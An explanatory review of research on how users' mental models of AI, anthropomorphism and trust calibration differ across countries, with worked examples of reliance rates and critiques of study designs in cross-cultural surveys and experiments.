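# How users' mental models of AI vary across cultures, and what this means for explanation and oversight

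## What are mental models, trust calibration and culture?

Anyone who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system for a while forms some idea of what kind of thing it is, where its answers come from and how often it goes wrong. Psychologists call this a mental model. Researchers who study AI use across cultures ask whether mental models differ between countries, languages and social groups, and whether the differences affect how well people catch a system's mistakes.

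Suppose a woman in Germany and a man in Brazil each ask the same chatbot whether a common painkiller is safe to take with their blood-pressure tablets. The chatbot tells both of them that it is. She calls a pharmacist, while he takes the painkiller. Nothing in this example shows that nationality explains the difference. She may live above the pharmacy. He may be a nurse who already knew the answer, or he may have asked the chatbot about medicines for a year without finding a mistake. We also can't tell who acted better, since that depends partly on whether the answer was right.

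### From a picture of the system to an act

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a mental model, in the setting of AI, as basically a user's understanding of the system. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot looks up each answer in a database will expect the same question to get the same answer, and will assume that a different answer reflects an update. Researchers infer such beliefs by asking people to think aloud, draw a diagram of the system, or predict its next output. These methods can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which people who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite understanding it poorly. A difference between two countries on one task may therefore not appear on another.

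A folk theory is an informal explanation that many users share and act on, whether or not it is accurate. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives examples from both ends of the debate about chatbots: that they are "just autocomplete", and that they are "protominds". Each theory mistakes one real feature for the whole. Developers do train these models to predict the next piece of text, and the finished systems do carry out tasks that look like thinking. Lin adds that "folk" describes the style of explanation, so an engineer can hold a folk theory too.

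Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. A user who assumes that a chatbot wouldn't mislead her because it would feel bad about it is anthropomorphising, and her assumption affects whether she checks its answers. A chatbot's design encourages anthropomorphism. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that follow-up questions and expressions of empathy influence how competent and trustworthy people take a model to be.

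*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A hospital clerk may distrust a translation tool and still use it all night because no interpreter is on shift. Ibrahim and colleagues list other drivers of reliance besides trust, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk. Fields also use the word "trust" differently, so two papers that report on it may have measured different things. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, starts from the common definition of trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability, then uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under vulnerability.

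In explainable AI (XAI), an explanation gives people reasons for a system's output. Whether a sentence explains anything depends on who reads it; Hoffman and colleagues call explanation an interaction rather than a property of statements. "We declined your loan because your debts exceed 40% of your income" helps an applicant who wants to know what to change, but does little for an auditor who wants to know how the model weighs debt. An explanation can describe the system's workings (an internalist explanation) or something outside the system, such as the bank's lending rules (an externalist one).

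Human oversight covers the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and question, correct or stop it. For example, a loan officer may have the power to reverse the system's refusals. That power alone does not guarantee effective oversight. Irlenbusch lists shifting blame and excessive conformity among the ways that delegation and override go wrong.

### Calibration as two rates

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is, case by case. A person can fail in two directions. Over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. (Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid more than its reliability warrants.) Two failures call for two numbers:

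- P(follow | AI right), the share of the AI's correct answers that the person follows
- P(follow | AI wrong), the share of its incorrect answers that the person follows

With perfect calibration, users would follow 100% of an AI's correct advice and none of its incorrect advice. *Engaging with AI* (2025), a study of interface design for high-stakes decisions, compares these two rates to see whether a new feature helps.

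Now suppose that an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two people use it, and each follows it 90 times.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 78 | 72 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| P(follow \| AI right) | 97.5% | 90% |
| P(follow \| AI wrong) | 60% | 90% |
| Overall reliance | 90% | 90% |

The first person follows the AI less often when it is wrong. The second follows it at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, as if picking at random which ten answers to reject. If every question has two options, so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, the first person ends with 86 correct answers and the second with 74. The AI alone would have scored 80, so the first person improves on it and the second does worse, even though both follow it equally often overall.

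An overall figure of 90% could mean that people followed anywhere from half of the wrong answers to all of them. So a researcher who knows only how often people in two countries follow an AI cannot tell which country's users calibrate their trust better. She can learn even less from a gap in average trust, because trust is an attitude and may not affect behaviour at all. Users in the country with higher trust might even be better calibrated, if the system works better in that country's language.

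Definitions of excessive reliance vary. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, lists several tests in use. One counts reliance as excessive when people accept the AI's suggestions more often than the AI is right. Both people above fail this test, since they accept 90 suggestions and only 80 are right. Another counts it as excessive when people accept wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones. Both people pass this one, so neither test distinguishes between them.

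As Raees and Papangelis discuss, the two rates do not separate cases where a user judged the AI's advice from cases where she already agreed with it. Suppose the first person had written down her own answers first, and these already matched the AI's on 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones she followed. She then changed her answer to match the AI's on only ten questions, eight times correctly and twice wrongly. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) deals with this by counting only the cases in which the user first disagreed with the AI. On that count her over-reliance is 20% (2 in 10), compared with 60% on the simpler rate, because ten of the 12 wrong answers she followed were ones she had already given herself. To identify such cases, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer before seeing the advice.

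*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) raises a deeper objection, which is that calibration assumes somebody knows the correct answer and the decision stays fixed while the person makes it. In its example, a hiker asks an AI which of two paths is shorter, gets a correct answer, and is harmed in a storm because that path has no shelter. The hiker's reliance was perfectly calibrated on length, but length was the wrong thing to ask about. The two rates make sense for the painkiller example but mostly don't for "should I move back in with my parents?" Two users from different places may want different things from a good decision about that, so a difference in how often they follow advice doesn't necessarily mean that either is wrong.

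When a question has a correct answer, people need some way of finding out what it was to calibrate their trust in an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer reasoning questions and then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-right assistant 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of good advice gave an assistant no advantage. Because calibration depends heavily on circumstances, two populations with identical attitudes could rely on AI at very different rates if one finds out sooner when it has erred.

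### What stands in for culture

Culture usually means something like the values, beliefs, norms and traditions that a group shares. Definitions vary widely (a 1952 count found 164), and researchers need something they can record for each participant, so they mostly use country, language, ethnicity or answers to a questionnaire about values.

Country is the easiest proxy for culture to use. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, argue that it works only if values are similar within countries and differ between them. There is some reason to expect this, since schools, media and political institutions tend to be national. But borders can be arbitrary. British administrators created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for convenience. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies of cultural values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries.

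*On Nationology: The Gravitational Field of National Culture* (2021) defends the nation as a unit of cultural analysis. Using the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, it finds that nations account for most of the variation once researchers average individuals into towns and regions. This is compatible with most variation lying between individuals in the same country. If 20 units of variance lie between countries and 80 between individuals who live side by side, averaging 100 people in each town shrinks the individual part a hundredfold, to 0.8. Country then accounts for 20 of the remaining 20.8 units, or 96%. Averaging may be fine for comparing countries, but a chatbot answers one person at a time, so the 80% that lies between individuals matters more.

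Computing research most often uses language as its main stand-in for culture. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of research on the cultural abilities of language technology, finds that 72.8% of the papers do this, while 22.2% use a country or region. These papers are mostly about systems, and studies of users may choose differently. Language does reflect some aspects of culture. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022) gives the example of Japanese, whose levels of formality reflect social hierarchy. But it also warns that language and culture are not interchangeable, because culture varies greatly among speakers of one language. Portuguese, for example, is spoken in Lisbon, Luanda and São Paulo.

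Ethnicity is an imperfect proxy for culture, because members of one ethnic group can live under different governments, speak different languages and disagree about most things. *On Nationology* finds that ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings add a negligible amount to what nation already explains.

The remaining option is to ask people about their values directly. The best-known scale runs from individualist cultures, which tend to see the self as separate from others, to collectivist cultures, which tend to see it as defined by relations to others. Someone near the individualist end might choose a job for the career, while someone near the collectivist end might first consider how it would affect their family. Measuring values is better than guessing them from nationality, as many studies do. Taras and colleagues quote one that scored participants' individualism by their country of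 origin. But questionnaires do not always work the same way in every country, and a value that nobody around a person shares looks more like personality than culture.

Another label that recurs in this literature is WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the populations that psychologists study most often. The first experiment by Jones and colleagues had a typical sample of 123 psychology undergraduates at an American university. The label is a useful warning about where a finding comes from, and the warning applies to much XAI research. But it describes people poorly, because Japan is industrialised, rich and democratic without being Western, and "non-WEIRD" lumps together most of humanity. All these stand-ins are best read as "partial windows", a phrase from *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026).

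### The chain from culture to oversight

The worry that culture affects the safe use of AI rests on four empirical claims: culture shapes people's mental models of AI, those models shape trust, trust shapes reliance, and reliance determines how well a human overseer does the job. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Part of the chain is an old idea in XAI. Hoffman and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that good explanations produce good mental models, which in turn produce appropriate trust and better performance. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) adds some support, describing an experiment with 100 participants in which learning was a key step towards appropriate reliance. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, with guidance that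 was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. This is a correlation among individuals, so it doesn't justify inferring countries' error rates from their enthusiasm for AI.

Even if every link between culture and oversight holds, the overall effect may be small. In the simplest case, where each step affects only the next, standardised effects multiply. Four links of strength 0.5, which would be large for psychology, give an overall effect of about 0.06. Culture may also affect oversight independently of the user's mental model of the AI. For example, a junior official can see that the system has made a mistake but say nothing because her superior has already approved the result.

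## Do people in different countries picture AI differently?

People in different countries give different answers when researchers ask what AI should be like or which jobs it shouldn't be used for. It is less clear whether they also have different ideas of how an AI system works, because few studies have asked people about this in more than one country.

Quotations won't settle whether people in different countries picture AI differently. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, a survey of public opinion in eight countries, one respondent from Nigeria wrote that AI "will bring the dawn of a new age", while another felt "a little bit of fear" at not knowing its limits. A writer could choose between these quotations to portray Nigerians as either hopeful or anxious about AI.

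### The AI people would like to have

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, start from two models of the self. In the independent model, a person is separate from her surroundings, acts on her own goals, and changes her surroundings to suit them. In the interdependent model, she is connected to other people and her surroundings, and adjusts to them. These models are closely related to the labels individualist and collectivist. Psychologists have mostly used the models to explain how people treat each other. Ge and colleagues extend them to machines, reasoning that an AI product is part of a person's surroundings. Someone who thinks surroundings should stay in the background will want an AI that waits for instructions, while someone used to taking cues from them may welcome an AI that takes the initiative.

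Earlier research suggested that European Americans lean towards the independent model, Chinese people lean towards the interdependent one, and African Americans draw on both. The theory therefore predicts that African Americans will fall between the other two groups. This prediction can be wrong in more ways than a prediction about only two groups.

A pilot study tested the starting assumption with 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Each chose one of seven pictures of a person and an environment, joined by two arrows of different sizes, to show how the two should ideally influence each other. A score of 1 meant the environment strongly influences the person, and 7 meant the reverse. European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese respondents 3.62. The gap between the two American groups could be due to chance. Group membership accounted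 for 7% of the variation in answers, so people within each group still differed considerably.

The main survey had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese respondents. Each read about one of six imagined future AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species. They then rated how important it was for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected to it. Finally, they made nine choices between an AI with less capacity to influence people and one with more. For example, they chose between an AI without feelings and one with them, and between an AI that works in the background and one that takes part in social situations.

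| | European American | African American | Chinese | Variation that group accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Choices in favour of the more influential AI | 24% | 36% | 68% | 33% |

The differences in the last row are large by the standards of psychology. Among Chinese respondents, 82% preferred an AI that has feelings, compared with 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans. An AI that needs care from people appealed to 59% of Chinese respondents and 17% of European Americans.

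Chinese respondents also wanted control over AI, though somewhat less of it. They averaged 3.72 out of 5, well above the middle of the scale. The two American groups did not differ significantly. These results do not justify removing the off switch from the Chinese version of a product.

All these answers are about an ideal AI that nobody had used. A person could want an AI with feelings while thinking of the chatbot on their phone as just a search engine. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the preferences predict how people interact with real systems. What people want from AI is a weaker guide to their behaviour than how much they trust it, and trust is itself an imperfect guide.

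The survey also tests the theory less directly than it seems to, because only the pilot included questions about the self and its environment. We therefore can't tell whether the people with a more interdependent view were the ones who wanted connection with AI. In an exploratory analysis, the importance people gave to control and connection accounted for a little under half of the gap between European American and Chinese respondents in how influential they wanted AI to be. But the importance people give to control and connection is itself an attitude to AI, so this mostly shows that some attitudes to AI are correlated.

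### The jobs people fear AI taking

In *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries, with samples that matched each population on age and gender. They asked how afraid people were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist.

Their model assumes that people have a mental checklist for each job:

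1. A participant rates, from 0 to 100, how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good judge should be. She does the same for the other five jobs.
2. She rates how far AI "at its full potential" could have each of these eight traits.
3. For each job, the researchers count the traits on which AI's rating is at least as high as the job requires. This gives a match score from 0 to 8.
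4. The model predicts that the higher the match, the less she will fear AI in that job.

Suppose a person thinks that a care worker needs 90 for warmth and 60 for intelligence, and that AI could reach 40 and 95. AI then matches one of the two requirements, intelligence. That person may fear an AI care worker without doubting its intelligence. Two people with identical pictures of AI can also differ in their fears, because they expect different things of a care worker. Counting matches is crude, since an AI that falls one point short of the required warmth gets the same score as one that falls 50 points short.

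Average fear of AI was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64 out of 100, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. To test whether individual differences alone could produce such gaps, Dong and colleagues built 20 imaginary countries by drawing answers at random from the whole pool. Across the six jobs, the variance between countries, a measure of how far their averages spread out, ranged from 1.0 to 4.2 in the imaginary countries and from 13.2 to 37.1 in the real ones, so individual differences alone don't explain the gaps. Still, AI judges were the most or second-most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second-least feared in 17.

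Among individuals, fear was about one point lower for each additional matched trait, but the match score explained only 0.4% of the variation. When the researchers averaged the answers by country and job, the score explained 40%. Averaging removes most of the noise between individuals, as it did for the towns and regions in the World Values Survey. A health ministry might use the model to anticipate how a country will react to AI doctors, but a doctor could learn almost nothing from it about an individual patient. Some of the 40% comes from differences between jobs that hold across countries. When the researchers allowed each job its own baseline level of fear, the score explained 15%.

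People's ratings of AI's potential, on their own, explained almost none of the variation between country averages, while what people required of the job explained 28.5%. How well the two matched explained more than either did alone.

The expected pattern did not appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries. Dong and colleagues are reluctant to read much into this, since a few exceptions are likely among 20 countries. But they suggest that the checklist of traits may no longer be a major concern where people have little fear of AI. The model also underestimated fear of AI judges, so something other than these eight traits must worry people about them.

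Before rating AI, every participant watched a one-minute video that explained it using self-driving cars, the voice assistant Siri and online advertising. The video helped people in Lagos and Seoul rate roughly the same thing, but it also means the ratings partly reflect a picture of AI that the researchers had just given participants. The researchers then asked them to imagine beyond that picture, to AI "at its full potential".

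### AI authority in India

India was among the most fearful countries in that survey, but *Because AI is 100% right and safe* (Kapania, Siy and colleagues, 2022) reports high acceptance of AI there. The researchers interviewed 32 people in India and surveyed 459, of whom 79.2% indicated that they accepted AI decisions. They describe this as "AI authority", meaning that people grant AI a legitimate power to influence what they do, without adequate evidence of what the system can do.

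People's views of AI differed partly because they compared it with the human institutions they already knew. Bad experiences with those institutions contributed to the belief that a machine would be more reliable and fairer. For example, a man who expects the local loan officer to favour relatives may reasonably prefer an AI, which has no relatives to favour. But his experience only tells him about the officer. If developers trained the AI on that officer's past decisions, it may have learned to favour the same families.

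Kapania and colleagues found that users showed their acceptance of AI authority through faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude. Of these, self-blame may do the most harm to trust calibration. A user who blames herself for a wrong answer, perhaps because she phrased the question badly, learns nothing from it about how often the system is wrong.

More recent figures from India also suggest a lot of trust in AI. The polling company Ipsos (2026) reports that 80% of its respondents in India trust AI not to discriminate, and that 63% fully trust it to deliver without needing to verify the output. Ipsos presents these figures under the heading "Trust, but Verify", but the second figure suggests that most respondents see no need to verify.

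India can appear both fearful and accepting partly because the surveys used different questions. Someone can accept an AI deciding on their loan and still fear an AI judge. People in different countries also use rating scales differently, and respondents who gave high numbers to everything would look fearful on one survey and trusting on another. Kapania and colleagues surveyed only India, so their 79.2% shows that acceptance was common among the people they asked, but not that it was more common than in, say, Canada.

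### What chatbot users think they are using

For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) interviewed regular chatbot users in the United States and India and watched them work on a shared screen. In both countries, people spoke of chatbots as "reading" and "thinking". Some meant this only as shorthand, but many assumed that if a chatbot links to a page, it has read and understood the page, so its answer must reflect what the page says. They took the links as proof of accuracy, and few people clicked on them. One American said there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

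This folk theory, which people in both countries hold, could easily lead to over-reliance. Some of the Indian interviewees also saw chatbots as neutral collectors of what humans have written. One called chatbots "nothing but a library". Another used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, to avoid the one-sided opinions of officials and news channels. Many said that chatbots let them escape the bias of the mainstream media, apparently without considering that the models had learned from much of the same material.

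CNTI sees a tendency towards automation bias among the Indian interviewees. That seems a little one-sided, since the Americans also trusted links they hadn't opened, and one of them said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". The interviews don't show how much more common the library theory is in India, and CNTI deliberately avoids counting. CNTI's own account, that chatbots answer from patterns and not from reasoning, is also close to the "just autocomplete" theory, which Lin lists as a misconception. The library theory is partly right about chatbots that search the web, because they do fetch documents, but it leaves out that somebody or something then decides which documents to use and how to summarise them. Only one interviewee, an American, wondered how much of an answer came from each source.

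Some users outside the West doubt that chatbots are neutral. In *AI Ethics and Social Norms* (2025), which draws on interviews with people from Iran, Germany and the United States, participants from non-Western regions were particularly likely to bring up cultural bias in AI. Yet one Iranian participant hoped that systems like ChatGPT would help people understand each other across cultures.

Some people in China use chatbots for fortune-telling, a much older practice. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China*, analysed 1,045 posts from the social media platforms RedNote and Weibo and interviewed 20 people who had asked a chatbot to tell their fortune. Users often give the chatbot their date and time of birth, tell it to act as a professional fortune-teller, and name the classic texts it should follow. Among the posts that named a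 method, about two-thirds used Bazi, a traditional Chinese system based on the time of birth. Users asked most often about romance and careers, and a few wanted help finding lost property.

The interviewees used chatbot fortune-telling more for emotional support than for accurate prediction, and the results rarely changed their initial beliefs or decisions. About 61% of the posts were positive, but some of these were jokes about AI replacing human fortune-tellers. Among the posts that discussed the practice in general, reliability and safety were the most common subject, including the worry that AI just tells people what they want to hear. Chinese tradition clearly influenced the role that people gave the chatbot, but they seem to have relied only modestly on its answers. People who post about their fortunes on social media may take the practice less seriously than those who don't.

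Conversation records avoid relying on what people say about themselves. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who agreed to share their whole ChatGPT history. Some uses stood out in particular countries. Health was a prominent subject in India and Brazil, and Brazilians also used ChatGPT to reflect on themselves. Nigerians asked about current events, Pakistanis used it to translate between Urdu and English, and both groups asked about religion.

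These records show what people ask ChatGPT for, but we have to guess what they think it is. A Nigerian who asks about a verse of scripture might see ChatGPT as a preacher, or as a quick way to find the passage. The clearest hint comes from conversations in which users express themselves rather than seek information or delegate a task. Over three years, these rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more of all conversations, which suggests that people increasingly treat ChatGPT as something to confide in. But this happened in all four countries, so it is poor evidence of a cultural difference. Personal use also varied little between countries, from 55% to 64% of conversations.

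Even the local uses may partly reflect who took part. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited people through a website for paid online tasks, and warn that their sample does not represent any country's population. The Brazilian participants were mostly women, with a median age of 32, while three-quarters of the Pakistani participants were men, and the median age was 24. If self-reflection stands out in Brazil, age and gender could be part of the reason.

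### Culture or institutions?

The Indian evidence suggests that people in different countries may see AI differently because some are richer, have used it more, or have learned to expect less from their courts and banks, rather than because their cultures differ.

Familiarity with AI does not explain what Ge and colleagues found. People who were more familiar with AI wanted more connection with it, but the Chinese respondents wanted the most connection and were the least familiar. The differences between groups also barely changed when the researchers controlled for age, gender, household income and familiarity. The gap between European American and Chinese respondents on the importance of control fell from 0.49 to 0.44. However, the researchers measured income relative to others in the same country, so controlling for it can't rule out an effect of national wealth. They also didn't measure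 respondents' experience of institutions.

The 20-country survey allows a more direct comparison. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between fear of AI in each job and a country's gross domestic product, rule of law, religiosity or score on an index of AI development. That counts against the simple explanation that wealth or good courts determine how people feel about AI. But individualism and the other standard scores for national culture showed no significant correlation either. With only 20 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed moderate effects of any of these factors.

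We might also see a null result if bad institutions make some people like AI more and others like it less. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) describes two ways that institutions could affect opinions of AI. On the "stewardship" pathway, people who trust their institutions welcome AI because they expect it to be governed responsibly. On the "substitution" pathway, people who distrust the humans in charge welcome AI as a replacement. Bad courts would make AI less popular on the first pathway and more popular on the second. If both operate, their effects could cancel out in a comparison of national averages.

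There is some evidence for each. The Indian users who hoped that a machine would be fairer than an official, or less biased than a news channel, fit the substitution pathway. But *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study in Taiwan in which low trust in government and companies went with low trust in AI. It also cites cross-national research in which people with little confidence in national institutions tended to be sceptical of AI. These findings are the opposite of what the Indian interviews suggest, so any general rule about weak institutions and trust in AI seems doubtful.

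Institutions can also affect why people use a chatbot without changing how accurate they think it is. Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, told the German broadcaster DW that India is "a very censorial society" and that people feel safer asking a chatbot some questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about sex because she can't ask her doctor may not think it knows more than the doctor.

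Flanders and Nungsari tested a wider range of explanations, using provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 country samples. The strongest predictor of whether someone thought AI was good for humanity was optimism about science and technology in general, which was among the leading predictors in every country. The researchers also sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, but not by their opinions of AI. The share with a favourable view of AI ranged only from 49.1% to 62.2% across these groups, and most of the variation in opinion was within groups. Secular thinking was associated with a better opinion of AI in one group, but there were signs of the opposite in another, whose members trusted institutions and joined civic organisations.

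Results like these make it hard to say that a culture has one picture of AI. They also don't show that institutions matter more than culture, partly because the two are difficult to separate. Ge and colleagues define culture broadly enough to include policies and social norms, so a widespread practice of bribing loan officers would count as part of a country's culture. The distinction still matters in practice. If people trust an AI lender because human loan officers are corrupt, honest lending could change their minds within a few years. A sense of being connected to one's surroundings would probably change more slowly.

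The two explanations may also apply to different attitudes. Bad institutions could plausibly lead people to believe that AI is fair, but it is hard to see why they would make anyone want an AI that needs looking after. The theory of the self explains that preference more convincingly, although nobody has yet tested it on the same people whose preferences it is supposed to explain. For the institutional explanation, Flanders and Nungsari could not tell which pathway people were on, because the World Values Survey does not ask whether they would like AI to replace a particular institution. A good start would be to add that question and name the institution, such as a court or a bank.

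## Do some populations see AI as more human, and does that make them trust it more?

Most of Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents wanted an AI that has feelings, which is less of a safety concern than believing that a chatbot already has them. If people in some countries humanise AI more than others do, they could be more likely to rely on it too much, and a warning that works in Germany might be too weak for Indonesia.

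Countries seem to differ in how human they find a chatbot, but the highest ratings don't come from the countries many researchers would have expected. There is much less evidence that seeing AI as more human makes people trust it.

### Ten countries rate the same chatbot

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants wrote in a language of their country, mostly about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions. Participants then rated the chatbot on ten attributes. One scale ran from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike).

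About 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike. Even more called it intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) or conscious (75%).

The country averages for human-likeness fell into two clusters. Participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil rated the chatbot 3.98 on average, while those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea rated it 3.29. The gap is about 0.57 standard deviations, so two people from the same cluster often differed by more than the two averages did.

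Chance doesn't explain the size of the gap between the clusters. The researchers identified the clusters after seeing the data, and sorting countries by their averages always produces some gap between the top and the bottom. But if the ten countries were identical, samples of 100 people would put the top six only about 0.18 points above the bottom four, and the actual gap was 0.69.

The reason for the difference between the clusters is less clear. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared the ratings with each country's cultural distance from the United States, a score based on how differently people in two countries answer questions about values and beliefs. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.127). The high-scoring countries are also poorer on average than the low-scoring ones. People in some countries may give higher ratings on any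 scale, or GPT-4o may have been more pleasant to talk to in Portuguese than in Korean. Novelty is a less likely explanation, because people who had used AI a lot gave much the same ratings as people who hadn't.

Three-quarters of participants called the chatbot conscious, but when the researchers asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%). These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into categories, and two human coders who checked a sample often disagreed with each other.

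Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that people humanise a chatbot because of how it writes, not because they imagine it is sentient. This doesn't quite follow, because participants were asked for reasons, and people tend to give reasons they can observe. A man who is certain his neighbour is conscious would also point to what she says and does. But asking people in a questionnaire whether a chatbot is conscious may give them the idea. We can't tell from either result how many participants would have thought of the chatbot as conscious if nobody had asked.

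### Making the chatbot more humanlike

To test whether seeing a chatbot as human makes people trust it, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues varied two aspects of GPT-4o's behaviour in their second experiment. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil). They changed the chatbot because comparing countries can't show whether one causes the other, since countries differ in so many other ways.

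| | Less humanlike | More humanlike |
|---|---|---|
| Design characteristics | Robot emoji, neutral tone, fast and consistent replies | Human emoji, a local name, informal tone with emojis, replies of varying speed and length |
| Conversational sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, asks social follow-up questions, adapts to the user's style |

Combining the two aspects gives four chatbots, and each participant talked to one. Compared with the least humanlike chatbot, humanlike characteristics alone raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.20 points on the five-point scale. Sociability alone raised them by 0.18, and both together raised them by 0.39, so the effects added up. This combined increase was a little over half the gap between the two clusters of countries.

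Participants gave the more humanlike chatbot higher ratings on seven of the ten attributes, but did not find it significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

To measure trust, the researchers used a version of the trust game, an experiment from economics. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI then decided how much to give back. A participant who sends 50 points keeps 50, and the AI receives 150. She finishes with 125 if the AI returns 75, but only 50 if it returns nothing. The researchers told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points, so sending a lot was risky.

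People sent almost the same amount to the most humanlike chatbot as to the least humanlike one, a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (d = 0.002). A further test ruled out an average effect as large as d = 0.2, which psychologists usually call small, so the null result can't be explained just by a small sample. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

People did send more messages to the most humanlike chatbot (d = 0.25). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the humanlike chatbot would have sent more messages about 57% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since that chatbot asked follow-up questions and people tend to answer questions.

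Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not change because the redesign did not affect how competent people thought the chatbot was. That seems plausible, since people can enjoy someone's company without trusting them to do skilled work.

The result is weaker evidence about over-reliance than it seems. The trust game measures whether people expect the AI to be generous, and the questionnaire measures whether they say they trust it. Neither required participants to decide whether to follow an answer that might be wrong. A warm manner could still make people less likely to check medical advice, even if it doesn't make them send a chatbot more money. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to medical or financial advice, or to emotional support in a crisis.

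Users may also react differently to the same humanlike feature in a more serious conversation. *Mental health chatbots face a cultural divide over emoji use* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which Americans disliked emojis from chatbots that help with anxiety or depression, while Chinese users accepted the chatbots regardless of style. In the food conversations, emojis were one of several features that together made Americans rate the chatbot as more human.

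### Does the effect depend on culture?

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think humanlike design shows little average effect because it has opposite effects in different countries. They call its effects "culturally contingent".

The main examples are Brazil and Japan. Brazilians who talked to a more humanlike chatbot were keener to use it again, engaged with it more, saw it more as a friend and reported more trust. In Japan, people who talked to the chatbot with a humanlike design but no added warmth were less keen to use it again, saw it less as a friend and reported less trust. If this contrast is real, a company that made its chatbot more humanlike to please Brazilians would put off its Japanese customers.

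The evidence for the contrast is weak, mainly because the experiment was too small to compare countries. Each chatbot had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect effects of about d = 0.4 or larger. The full redesign's effect on human-likeness was smaller, about d = 0.32 in the whole sample.

That effect was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. If the redesign had the same effect in all six countries, each country would have roughly a 62% chance of producing a significant result with samples of this size, so we'd expect three or four to do so. The paper's abstract describes the increase as reliable across all the countries, and its results section treats the three non-significant results as support for variation between countries, but the data don't establish either claim.

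To show that culture changes an effect, researchers have to test the difference between countries directly. Finding a significant effect in one country and a non-significant effect in another isn't enough. For example, a redesign might raise ratings by 0.45 points in one country and 0.25 in another, each with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 0.17. The first effect is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is only 0.20, with a standard error of 0.24, so the true difference could easily be zero.

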